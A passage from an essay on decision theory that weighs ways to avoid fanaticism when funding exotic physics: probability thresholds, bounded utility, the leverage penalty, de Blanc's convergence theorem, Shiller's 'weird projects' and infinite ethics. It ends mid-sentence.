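The worst problem for research is that the agent's decision depends on how the work is divided. Suppose the agent ignores any chance below one in a million, and a physics programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of lifting the cap on utility. If the prize is large enough, the agent pays for the programme. But suppose an administrator splits it into 1,000 grants, each of which adds a 1 in 100 million chance. An agent that judges the grants one at a time gives each a value of zero and rejects them all, even though the experiments, the total cost and the overall chance of success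 are the same as before. Bundling has the opposite effect. An agent would reject 100 separate projects with a 1 in 10 million chance each, but the same projects could be accepted as a single programme.

The agent could try to judge all its grants together, but it would then have to decide how much to include, such as one year's budget, its whole lifetime, or everything humanity will ever spend on physics. The more it includes, the fewer chances fall below the threshold. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Global Priorities Institute), Petra Kosonen makes the related argument that concern for the far future can survive even if we discount small probabilities.

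Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version of the rule, called "tail discounting". The agent sets aside the very best outcomes, up to a combined probability of ε, does the same with the very worst, and uses these outcomes only to break ties. This solves one problem with the simple rule, which could lead the agent to ignore a likely success just because it could take a million slightly different forms, each with a tiny probability.

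Tail discounting still has a strange result: the value of a grant depends on how much other laboratories have already done. If nobody else is working on the problem, the first 100 grants raise the total chance of success only to 1 in a million, so they matter only to break ties. The other 900 count in full. If other laboratories have already created a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, even the first grant counts in full. So the agent ignores a small increase in the chance of success when the research is new, but will pay enormous sums for the same increase once the field is well established.

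Ignoring small chances can also make an agent avoid information, which is a serious defect in a rule for funding research. Suppose a free pilot experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a promising result, which would raise the chance of eventual success to 1 in 10,000. Any other result would mean that success is impossible. The overall chance of success is 1 in 10 million, so an agent that ignores chances below one in a million gives the project no value today. But it knows it would spend a fortune after a promising result. From its present point of view, the experiment carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of making it waste that fortune, so it would pay to have the experiment cancelled. Russell notes that theories of this kind can give information a negative value even in simple cases.

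### Putting a ceiling on utility

The other main way out is to let utility level off. A convenient example is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

where x is the amount of some good and k sets how quickly utility approaches its ceiling of 1. It reaches 0.63 when x equals k and 0.99995 when x is ten times k.

An agent like this deals with the genie sensibly. If k is a million years, the woman makes seven trades and stops with a 99.3% chance of ten million happy years. Another trade could add less than 0.00005 to the utility of winning, but would cut her chance of getting it by 0.1%. The choice of k matters a lot, though. If k were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, she would make 1,001 trades, and her chance of winning would fall to 37%.

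The drawback is that her attitude to risk changes with the size of the stakes. If k is 1,000 lives, she prefers a 10% chance of creating 100 lives to creating five for certain. But if both numbers are multiplied by 1,000, she prefers creating 5,000 for certain to a 10% chance of creating 100,000. Wilkinson finds this hard to justify for someone who thinks that every life adds the same value. He also argues that any non-fanatic whose attitude to risk doesn't change in this way must give huge importance to a tiny difference in probability somewhere, as people who ignore small chances do at their threshold.

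What does a ceiling do to research? Let one cap again be everything known physics allows, and suppose research costs an amount c and has a probability p of producing an extra amount V. With this utility function, the research is worth its cost when

p × u(V) > u(c).

The table gives the lowest acceptable chance of success, to the nearest power of ten, for research that costs 10⁻¹⁵ caps.

| Prize | No ceiling | High ceiling (k = 1,000 caps) | Low ceiling (k = 0.1 caps) |
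|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cap | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 100 caps | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 1 million caps | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 10³⁰ caps | 1 in 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |

The agent with a high ceiling behaves almost exactly like an unbounded agent until the prize gets close to 1,000 caps. After that, bigger prizes no longer make up for worse odds, so it would turn down Dyson's wager at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But it would still fund a project with a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of yielding 100 times everything known physics allows, a choice most people would call fanatical.

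The agent with a low ceiling still trades some of its sure gain for research. It does so even if it expects to get one cap, which already gives it 99.995% of the utility it could ever have. The prize can add almost nothing, but giving up part of the sure gain takes away almost nothing either, and both amounts shrink by the same factor. So with this function, a fixed amount that the agent is sure to have anyway cancels out of the comparison. Russell uses a function of the same form to show that an agent with a ceiling can still ignore events in ancient Egypt, as long as it knows exactly what they were.

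What changes near the ceiling is how research compares with protection. Suppose the agent expects to get x and can spend the same money in one of two ways. Research would add a probability p of an unlimited prize. Protection would remove a probability q of losing everything. If both probabilities are small, protection is better when

q × u(x) > p × (1 − u(x)).

For an agent that expects one cap:

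- With the high ceiling, u(x) is about 0.001. A one in a billion chance of the prize is worth as much as removing a one in a million risk of losing everything.
- With the low ceiling, u(x) is about 0.99995. Removing a one in a billion risk is worth as much as a 1 in 45,000 chance of the prize.

The same comparison applies to a laboratory experiment that could create a new universe with an unlimited payoff. The agent with a high ceiling would run the experiment even if it were several hundred times more likely to destroy our universe than to create a new one. The agent with a low ceiling would run it only if success were about 22,000 times more likely than disaster.

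An agent with a low ceiling therefore still cares about tiny probabilities, but different ones. Tarsney argues similarly that a person with bounded utility who expects a very good future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction to saving a life for certain. Some of this protective work would be physics, such as finding out whether an experiment could trigger vacuum decay.

Agents with bounded utility can also give too much weight to unlikely bad news. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was as good as it seems, utility is already near its ceiling and further improvements hardly count. The citizens may therefore choose a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false.

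The same thing could happen with other civilizations. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that distant aliens already supply ten times k of what it values, and sees a 0.1% chance that there are no aliens. An extra unit is worth e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much if the aliens don't exist. After weighting by probability, the unlikely case still counts 22 times as much as the likely one. The agent would therefore plan its research almost entirely for the case where there are no aliens.

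The function has a ceiling but no floor, so utility can fall without limit if x can be negative. An agent that used it to count suffering as negative value would be fanatical about preventing suffering, and a tiny chance of a sufficiently miserable child universe could outweigh any sure benefit. Adding a floor solves this problem. But Russell proved that, given some standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent with both limits must either let its decisions depend on known events that they don't affect or deny that gains in one place can always make up for losses in another.

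The incentive to do the research would disappear completely only if utility became perfectly flat. Tarsney considers a function that assigns maximum utility to any outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives. An agent sure of reaching that level would have no reason to do more physics research. It would also have no reason to prefer two trillion such lives to one trillion, even if it could add the extra trillion with certainty and without giving anything up. Tarsney finds this implausible, and anyone who thinks that more happy lives are always better would surely agree.

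Someone might find a ceiling on value plausible without being certain of it. Many philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about values as we handle uncertainty about facts, by maximizing an expected score across the competing theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on this approach, anyone who gives even a small probability to a fanatical theory must act like a fanatic, because the stakes under that theory can always grow large enough to outweigh the others. A funder who was 99% sure that value has a ceiling would then have to keep accepting the genie's trades.

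## Evidence for physics with enormous payoffs, and how far to believe it

Another way to resist the argument for research is to treat a claim as less likely the more would be at stake if it were true. Unlike ignoring small chances or capping utility, this changes the agent's probabilities. In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a story about what can happen when an agent reasons this way.

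Suppose a physicist shows a colleague an explanation of dark energy whose equations are simple and fit all the data that telescopes have collected. If the equations are true, our descendants will be able to compute with dark energy and create about a googolplex of people (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive today can affect all of them. The colleague thinks the chance of being in such a position is about 1 in a googolplex, and concludes that the equations must be wrong.

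The physicist suggests that the effects of her actions might cancel out exactly. Her colleague answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the physicist's share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. The colleague still finds that share of a googolplex far too large to believe in, whatever the telescopes show.

Real measurements of dark energy help test whether it is fading, and nothing in them suggests such a payoff. But the colleague's rule would apply to any discovery that promised a large enough payoff, which makes it a strange rule for a scientist. Yudkowsky took it seriously because it is an attempt to solve a real problem with unbounded utility.

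### How a short description can promise so much

The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from 1964, measures the description by the length of a computer program that makes the same predictions. A 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, but evidence can easily overcome that. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had the same probability beforehand.

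But a short program can describe an enormous number. Mathematicians write 3↑↑3 for 3 to the power of 3³, which is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 for a tower of exponents containing that many threes. A few lines of code could compute 3↑↑↑3, given unlimited time and memory. A theory that some experiment would release 3↑↑↑3 joules therefore takes only slightly longer to describe than a theory that it would release a thousand, so its prior probability is not much lower.

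In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Such powers would take a long description, which makes them very improbable. If each bit of description halves the probability, 332 bits would be enough to offset a threat to 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰. Offsetting a threat to a googolplex of lives would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than a googolplex.

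The stranger might also kill those people if he does get the money, but that removes the reason to pay him only if he is exactly as likely to kill them either way. With so many lives at stake, the slightest difference in likelihood determines whether to pay him, and his threat is at least slight evidence about what he will do.

To see what happens to expected utility, suppose there is one hypothesis of each length n, with probability 2⁻ⁿ and a payoff, if true, of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

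| Length in bits | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 4,294,967,296 | 134,217,728 |

The sum does not converge, and the problem is worse than in the St Petersburg game, where each possibility adds the same amount. Here each new hypothesis adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so an agent that adds them up in order always acts on the wildest one it has thought of so far.

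The probabilities of all possible payoffs must add up to 1, so most huge payoffs must be extremely unlikely. This doesn't solve the problem, because a complexity prior makes exceptions for huge numbers that are easy to describe, such as a googolplex. Yudkowsky also considered penalizing hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. That would remove the problem, but then we should suspect that the galaxies are just lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computation than real galaxies.

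### De Blanc's theorem

The series uses made-up payoffs, so one might hope that an agent's actual hypotheses are better behaved. In general they aren't, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. He modelled the environment as an unknown function that takes a number (the agent's action) and returns another (the result). The agent has tried finitely many actions. The theorem has three conditions:

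1. The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable function that fits the results so far.
2. Some computable function sets a floor, always above zero, under these probabilities.
3. Utility depends on the result, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried action does not converge. Expected utilities under a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded.

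The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest result that any of the first x programs gives for some untried action. B exceeds any computable function at infinitely many values of x. For each record-setting program, de Blanc built a hypothesis that reproduces everything the agent has seen and gives the untried action a utility of at least B. Because of the floor, the hypothesis's probability can't shrink faster than some computable function. Infinitely many of these hypotheses therefore have enough utility to offset their low probability, so the sum has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more.

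The proof works for any finite amount of data, so the agent can't solve this problem by running more experiments. However many it has run, there are always hypotheses that fit all the results and predict an absurd payoff from the next experiment.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result from single actions to whole policies. If utility is unbounded in both directions, in a way that a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

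The weakest assumption in the later paper is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc compared this to a person who cares about seeing their family but not about the family itself. The theorem as he stated it does not cover an agent that values the number of happy lives, whether or not it perceives them. Such an agent may still have the same problem, because the series above does not depend on perception, and de Blanc thought his argument might extend to some other utility functions.

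De Blanc also listed ways to avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, utility could equal the length of the shortest program that reproduces everything the agent perceives. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. However, it is hard to see why anyone would want this utility function. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest answer, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) also argues for one.

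Later work on ideal agents has not removed the difficulty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward across all computable environments, to goals other than reward. The paper proves that the generalized agent has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. But when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, any continuous utility function over complete histories is bounded.

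### How fast the odds must fall

Unbounded utility can still give a finite answer if large payoffs become unlikely fast enough. Let one cap again be everything that known physics allows, and suppose that if a research project succeeds, the chance of a payoff above x caps is x^−a, for any x of at least 1. This is a power law. If utility is proportional to payoff, the expected payoff from a success is

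1 + ∫ x^−a dx (from 1 to infinity) = a / (a − 1),

but only if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. The table applies this to a project with a 1 in a billion chance of success.

| a | Expected payoff from a success, in caps | Most the agent should spend, in caps | Share of the value from payoffs above a million caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | One millionth |
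| 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 87% |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Any finite amount | – |

If a is 2, an agent has an ordinary research budget and can almost ignore the wildest possibilities. If a is 1.01, the budget is still small, but it depends almost entirely on payoffs nobody has experienced. If a is 1, the budget has no limit despite diminishing returns, because even a tiny increase in the chance of success is worth more than any finite cost.

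Nobody could measure the exponent a precisely enough to know which case applies. The chance that a success yields more than a million caps is 1 in 1.15 million if a is 1.01, and 1 in 870,000 if a is 0.99. No foreseeable evidence could distinguish these two values, yet the agent's research budget is finite only if a is 1.01.

Uncertainty about a can make the expected payoff infinite even when the most likely value of a gives a finite one. If an agent is 99% sure that a is 2 and gives a 1% chance to its being 1, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 2 plus 1% of infinity, which is infinite. To have a limited budget, the agent must be completely certain that large payoffs become unlikely fast enough, or at least give the alternatives probabilities that themselves shrink fast enough. Sandberg and Manheim's observation that new theories tend to add limits is some reason to expect the probability of large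 payoffs to fall steeply, but it doesn't come close to justifying complete certainty.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability of a payoff should fall in proportion to its size. If one person decides the fate of N people, at most a handful of those N can be in that position, so someone picked at random from among them has about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. Before looking at any evidence, each of us should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to having that much influence.

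Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Under it, the expected payoff depends only on the strength of the stranger's evidence and not on the number of lives he promises, because N lives multiplied by a probability of 1/N is one life, whether N is a million or a googolplex.

The penalty isn't enough by itself, because infinitely many hypotheses that each contribute about one life still add up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the complexity penalty, so the contributions in the series above become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. De Blanc's theorem no longer applies, because its second condition requires a computable floor on the probability, and a probability that shrinks in proportion to the payoff has none.

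Humanity's own position seems to be a counterexample to the penalty. Yudkowsky used a deliberately rough figure of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that could exist in the reachable universe if things go well. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. Allowing a factor of ten for influence that is only partial, the prior probability of being among the few who decide the fate of the rest is

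(10 × 10¹¹) / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

This probability is tiny, but each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so about 226 bits are enough to overcome it. Our eyes send the brain roughly a million bits per second, and almost nobody in a galactic future would see what a person on Earth sees when looking around a room, so ordinary experience quickly provides enough evidence. If 10²⁰ simulated people had the same experience for every real one, we should expect correspondingly less influence, though it might still be large. Someone who also believes they are one of 10,000 people whose work saves that future needs only about 23 more bits.

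The same calculation gives the evidence needed for other stakes:

| Lives at stake | Prior probability | Evidence needed for about even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸⁰, Yudkowsky's figure | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 bits |
| 10⁹⁰, roughly what known physics allows on Ord's figures | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 259 bits |
| 10⁹³, a thousand times as many | 10⁻⁸¹ | 269 bits |
| 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ | About 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ bits |
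| A googolplex | About 1 in a googolplex | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

For most of the physics in the earlier cases, then, the penalty hardly hinders learning. Believing in a discovery that multiplied everything known physics allows by a thousand would take only ten more bits of evidence than we already need to believe in our own prospects. The prize in the fourth row is about large enough to offset the odds of making a universe at 10¹⁴ GeV. To believe in a prize that size, an agent would need more than 4,000 petabytes of data, even if every bit of data supplied a full bit of evidence.

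No evidence a person could get would be enough to justify believing in a payoff of a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimated that a century of experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Long before the evidence got that strong, it would be more likely that the person's neurons had rearranged by chance and produced a false memory of it. An infinite payoff, as in Dyson's wager, gets a prior probability of exactly zero.

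### Acting on a belief without holding it

Yudkowsky was not satisfied with the colleague's rule, because it forbids believing the stranger even in a version of the story where the sky tears open behind him. He considered two possible fixes.

The first is in the arithmetic. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Seeing it raises the probability of his claim from 1/N to 10⁹/N and the expected number of lives saved from one to a billion, so the listener should hand over five dollars. In the same way, the physicist's colleague could recommend spending money on her discovery, and more as the data improved, without ever believing in it.

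This gives sensible behaviour, but Yudkowsky found it suspicious, and it is odd that the listener pays while almost infinitely sure that the money will do no good. The colleague would also have to give sensible advice about other things that depend on the equations. Suppose the equations predict the result of an experiment next week, and someone offers a bet on it at even odds. The bet has no astronomical payoff, so the colleague, who is certain that the equations are false, would have no reason to trust their prediction.

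Yudkowsky's other repair is to reconsider the prior. People can't work out all the consequences of their assumptions, so they sometimes assign a probability they would reject if they could think for longer. Someone who sees overwhelming evidence for something they considered almost impossible should suspect that their original estimate was a mistake, because a well-calibrated person hardly ever meets evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 in favour of a claim with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. On this view, the physicist's colleague should look at how well the equations fit and give up the penalty. Yudkowsky admitted that this part was underspecified and described the whole problem as wide open.

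The difficulty is that probabilities at different times have to fit together. If H is the claim and E the evidence,

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E).

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 1 in 10¹² chance of seeing certain results, and would give the googolplex claim a 1 in 1,000 chance after seeing them. The colleague must then already give the claim a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵. Multiplying a googolplex by 10⁻¹⁵ makes almost no difference, so the claim should dominate the colleague's decisions before anyone has run the experiment.

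Yudkowsky answered that a person has to see such evidence, and that imagining it doesn't count, because people have limited computing power. Alex Mennen, a critic of the leverage penalty, replied that anyone who has already imagined the evidence and worked out how they would react clearly had enough computing power to do so. Mennen seems to be right. An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of lives must either refuse in advance to be persuaded, as the colleague does, or let the mere possibility of being persuaded dominate its decisions.

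### Should stakes affect belief at all?

A more basic objection is that the penalty adjusts beliefs to suit the utility function. Beliefs are supposed to describe the world, and what the world is like doesn't depend on whether anyone's expected utility is finite. If a utility function combined with reasonable beliefs leads to absurd choices, we should change the utility function or the decision rule.

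Hanson's argument partly answers this, because it depends on the number of people, not on utility. Similarly, someone told that they have won a lottery with a billion entrants should be suspicious because few people win, whether or not they want the money. But the argument works only when the stakes are people, or other things that could have found themselves making the decision. It doesn't cover a stranger who offers one person a moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as any so far. It also doesn't cover an agent that wants paperclips, since the agent could never have turned out to be one of the paperclips. Yudkowsky tried to cover such cases by counting every point in the web of causes and effects, whether or not it has a mind, but it is much less clear why an agent should think of itself as a random sample from those points.

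The penalty also doesn't determine which part of a story to reject. The physicist's claim has three parts: her equations are true, our descendants will use them to make a googolplex of people, and people today can affect whether that happens. Only the combination is improbable on Hanson's reasoning. The colleague could accept the equations on the strength of the data and conclude that the googolplex of people will never exist. This is better than rejecting good physics, but the colleague would have to be nearly certain that humanity will die out or otherwise fail to create those people, even if engineers have already built a working machine.

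Mennen raised a different objection in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*: the penalty may not make expected utility converge. Suppose the agent chooses a policy for every copy of itself that might exist. Accepting the stranger's offer looks good if there are N copies and one of them controls the fate of the rest, but bad if there are N copies, none has that power, and ordinary liars approach some of them. It looks good again if there are N² copies, of whom N each control the fate of N others, and bad again if there are N² copies and only liars. These cases continue without end, so the running total swings back and forth like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ⋯. Hanson's reasoning gives an answer only if the expected number of people is finite, which it does not guarantee.

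Mennen's suggested solution is to give every experience a weight, so that the weights of all experiences in the universe add up to 1. The stranger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times as much as the listener then implies that the listener's weight is far smaller than the listener thought. Expected utilities converge, but only because the weighting limits the total value of the universe. Mennen doubted that any such weighting exists in physics, and thought inventing one would be arbitrary.

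### In defence of being certain in advance

Some people defend a prior against vast payoffs even though they accept that it is dogmatic. Their best argument compares this prior with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 flips was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next flip is still one half, and we have learned nothing from the first 99. To learn from them, we must already believe that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. We can't justify this belief by its past success, since that would assume what we are trying to prove. We hold it because we couldn't learn anything otherwise. Likewise, they argue, an agent may assume that vast payoffs are vastly improbable, because it couldn't make decisions otherwise.

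This prior allows a voter to have a one in a million chance of deciding an election that matters to a million people. It also allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large payoff from physics if a physicist can give a specific reason to expect it. But it rules out the claim that research must be worthwhile because nobody can prove that it won't produce a googolplex of lives. Many arguments for exotic physics are of this kind. They are easy to make because anyone can add another exponent to a promised payoff, which is much easier than finding simple equations that fit petabytes of data.

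Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that such a prior can come from experience. Most actions have modest effects, so he proposed a bell curve for the value of an action, centred on zero, or a similar curve for its logarithm. If the unit is one century of life and the standard deviation is 1, an agent using the ordinary bell curve would need around 10¹⁶⁰ bits of evidence to believe that its actions could affect 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. With the logarithmic curve it would need about 24,000 bits, which is easy to get. We can't learn from everyday actions which curve is right for such extreme values, or whether either is.

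The comparison with Occam's razor has two weaknesses. Many other starting assumptions would also allow us to learn and make decisions, so usefulness alone doesn't single out a prior against vast payoffs. More importantly, evidence can overcome the penalty that Occam's razor places on complex theories. A theory that takes a thousand bits to describe needs roughly a thousand bits of evidence, which scientists can collect. But if an agent's prior against vast payoffs is strong enough to stop them from dominating its decisions under unbounded utility, then for large enough payoffs, no evidence the agent could ever get would overcome that prior. The agent can then fund physics sensibly, but it will be unable to believe the result if one of its projects discovers a large enough payoff.

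## Searching for ever stranger projects with infinite payoffs

An agent that keeps its unbounded utility, and does not rule out vast payoffs in advance, has no reason to stick to ideas that physicists take seriously, because a much sillier idea may promise a much bigger payoff. Shiller (2022), in *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, applied this reasoning to effective altruists ("EAs"), who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. If they accept Fanaticism, they should drop their present work and instead try to split the universe into copies, convert people to whichever religion offers the best odds of an eternal reward, or look for even stranger ideas.

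### Splitting the universe

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In a simple version of this view, an event with two possible results turns one universe into two complete ones, which together contain twice as much joy and suffering. Anyone who triggered such an event would double the value of everything that happened afterwards, and could do so repeatedly.

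Shiller thinks this version is almost certainly false, but gives it at least one chance in a quintillion (10¹⁸). That is the chance of three one-in-a-million claims all being true: that many-worlds is right, that the simple version of it is right, and that value really doubles when a universe splits. A thousand splits would multiply value by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, so the expected result is

10⁻¹⁸ × 10³⁰¹ = 10²⁸³

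times the value of the world as it is. If the chance were 10²⁰⁰ times smaller, the answer would still be 10⁸³. Even sixty splits would be enough for the expected gain to exceed the value of the whole world, because 2⁶⁰ is slightly more than a quintillion. Shiller adds, tongue in cheek, that nobody should stop to look for the mistake. At best they would lose a few hours finding out that the project isn't worth their time, and at worst they would miss a chance to multiply all the value on Earth.

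Some readers of the essay objected that branching happens anyway. On any version of many-worlds it does, since several thousand atoms of radioactive potassium decay every second in each human body, and a laboratory would add very little to this. But on the simple version, each extra split doubles the number of branches, however many splits have already happened. The objection therefore works only if that number is already infinite or nobody can change it.

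A better objection is that the simple version makes false predictions. If a quantum event with a 90% chance of result A and a 10% chance of result B is repeated 100 times, there is one branch for every possible sequence of results, and A comes up 80 times or more in fewer than one branch in a billion. If all branches counted equally, we should expect to see A about 50 times, but experiments produce it about 90 times. Physicists who accept many-worlds therefore give each branch a weight, here 90% for A and 10% for B at each repetition, and the weights always add up to 1. If value is weighted in the same way, a split only divides the existing value among the new branches.

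A fanatic can reply that the weights only measure what to expect, and that the lives in a branch count in full however small its weight. No experiment could refute this, since it is a claim about value. But the fanatic would still have to multiply by the number of branches, and physics may not define that number. An event with a 2 in 7 chance might create two branches or seven equal ones, and if the probability is irrational, no finite number of equal branches can match it.

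These are good reasons to put the chance of success far below one in a quintillion. But sixty more splits make up for each further factor of a quintillion, so the objections don't change the fanatic's calculation. The expected value might be negative, however, because splitting also multiplies suffering. Someone who thinks the world is bad on balance should try to prevent splitting.

### Research with no particular subject

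Shiller leans towards the third project, "absurdist research", which is a search for other remote possibilities. As far as Shiller knew, nobody was looking for ways to produce enormous value with probabilities far below one in a trillion. If the search has a one in a quintillion chance of finding an idea, and the idea has a one in a quintillion chance of multiplying the world's value by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected result is about 10⁻³⁶ × 10³⁰¹, or 10²⁶⁵ times the value of the world.

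An agent with unbounded utility has the same kind of incentive to search for strange projects even when no exotic physics is involved. A small chance that thinking about odd hypotheses will turn up a good one is enough, even if the agent has no theory, measurement or machine.

One weakness of the project, even for a fanatic, is that the agent may never act on what it finds, because the next hypothesis can always imply a larger payoff than all the earlier ones combined.

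The other weakness is that people can't estimate such probabilities well. Shiller points out that we can't reliably tell a one in a trillion hypothesis from a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) one, though they differ by a factor of 10⁸⁸. An agent that compares a thousand such ideas and picks the one with the highest score will probably pick one whose chances it has badly overestimated, and searching through more ideas makes this worse. A careful fanatic would correct for the bias, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

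Shiller does not want anyone to pursue these projects and treats them as evidence against Fanaticism. Arguments by Wilkinson and by Beckstead and Thomas persuaded Shiller that a fully consistent agent would be fanatical. Shiller concludes that being rational in this sense can be unreasonable, and would rather be reasonable, which means ignoring at least some chances of around one in a trillion.

We might decide which small chances to ignore by dismissing those that depend on absurd metaphysics and respecting those that are small because many ordinary things have to go right. Shiller suspects that this distinction mostly serves to save us embarrassment. A more promising option is to respect small chances in decisions that people face repeatedly, where the chances add up, and ignore them in one-off bets. A funder could then ignore most of the exotic physics in the earlier cases, because nobody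 can repeat a bet on the laws of nature.

### Why a fanatic might leave it for later

Carl Shulman, who had doubted whether laboratory universes add anything if infinitely many universes already exist, replied in a comment that even unbounded utility doesn't imply we should pursue the strange projects. He argued that the essay attaches vast consequences to the acts it highlights and forgets that ordinary acts might have them too. If perpetual motion, child universes or computers beyond the ordinary limits are possible, a much more advanced and stable civilization is far more likely to find and use them than we are. Shulman compared the essay to a caricature of aid to the poor, in which donors send all their food to famine regions by courier until the donors themselves starve.

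A rough calculation shows how strong this reply is. Let q be the chance that the right physics exists and V the value of exploiting it. Suppose that:

- a search today has a 10⁻¹² chance of making the difference between someone exploiting the physics and nobody ever doing so, which is worth 10⁻¹² × qV;
- the same money spent on safety raises the chance of a lasting, advanced civilization by 10⁻⁶, and such a civilization has a 1 in 10 chance of exploiting the physics, which is worth 10⁻⁷ × qV.

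Safety is 100,000 times better. Since q and V appear on both sides, they cancel, so a larger payoff doesn't strengthen the case for the search. That case now has to rest on the first two numbers, which people can at least debate sensibly.

Shiller accepted that a fanatic might reason this way, but suggested that people alive today might have more influence than later generations. That could happen if a civilization settles its goals early and then never cares about exotic physics. A fanatic should then work on those goals now rather than on building the machines. Some early research, such as work on the risk of vacuum decay, would also be worth doing now because it protects the civilization that will do the rest.

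Shulman's reply therefore changes when the research happens and who does it, but the reason to do it remains. For a fanatic, most of the value of survival comes from what the survivors might discover. If they never did the research, the qV term would disappear from the sum, and protecting them would have only its ordinary value.

### When the prize is infinite

So far we have assumed that V is finite. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, lists ways someone might cause an infinite amount of good. Most of them need new science, because the speed of light and the growth of entropy seem to limit our influence to a finite region. We might learn to build hypercomputers, which could carry out infinitely many steps, or to create child universes with infinite space and time. We might also be living in a simulation, inside a larger universe with looser limits. Carlsmith finds these possibilities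 hard to rule out completely.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom named the resulting difficulty the fanaticism problem. A theory that ranks infinite goods above all finite ones requires us to sacrifice anything finite for any chance of an infinite payoff. Carlsmith illustrates this with two buttons in a world where everyone is miserable. The blue button is certain to create a utopia lasting trillions of years. An agent that maximizes expected value would instead press the red button, which has a 1 in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that never ends. Graham's number is far larger than the number of people in the mugger's threat.

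Once a payoff is infinite, its probability stops mattering, as in Dyson's wager, and so does its quality. Carlsmith's example is a single, barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that floats in space forever. Its total happiness is infinite, so the same agent would destroy a finite utopia for a negligible chance of creating the lizard.

The trouble gets worse once we notice how many acts have some chance of an infinite payoff. The figures here are invented:

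| Option | Chance of an infinite good | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Protect civilization | 10⁻⁹ | Infinite |
| Research child universes | 10⁻¹⁵ | Infinite |
| Eat an apple | 10⁻⁴⁰ | Infinite |

The apple example comes from Shulman and is meant seriously. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many people exactly like you, who all make the same choice you do. Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about everything correlated with it, every choice then has infinite consequences. Carlsmith considers this a more plausible route to infinite influence than hypercomputers, because mainstream cosmology already allows for an infinite universe.

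Expected value therefore can't rank protecting civilization above eating an apple. If each option also has some chance of infinite harm, its expected value becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

### Comparing the chances of infinite outcomes

An obvious repair is to prefer whichever option has the highest value of

P(infinite good) − P(infinite harm),

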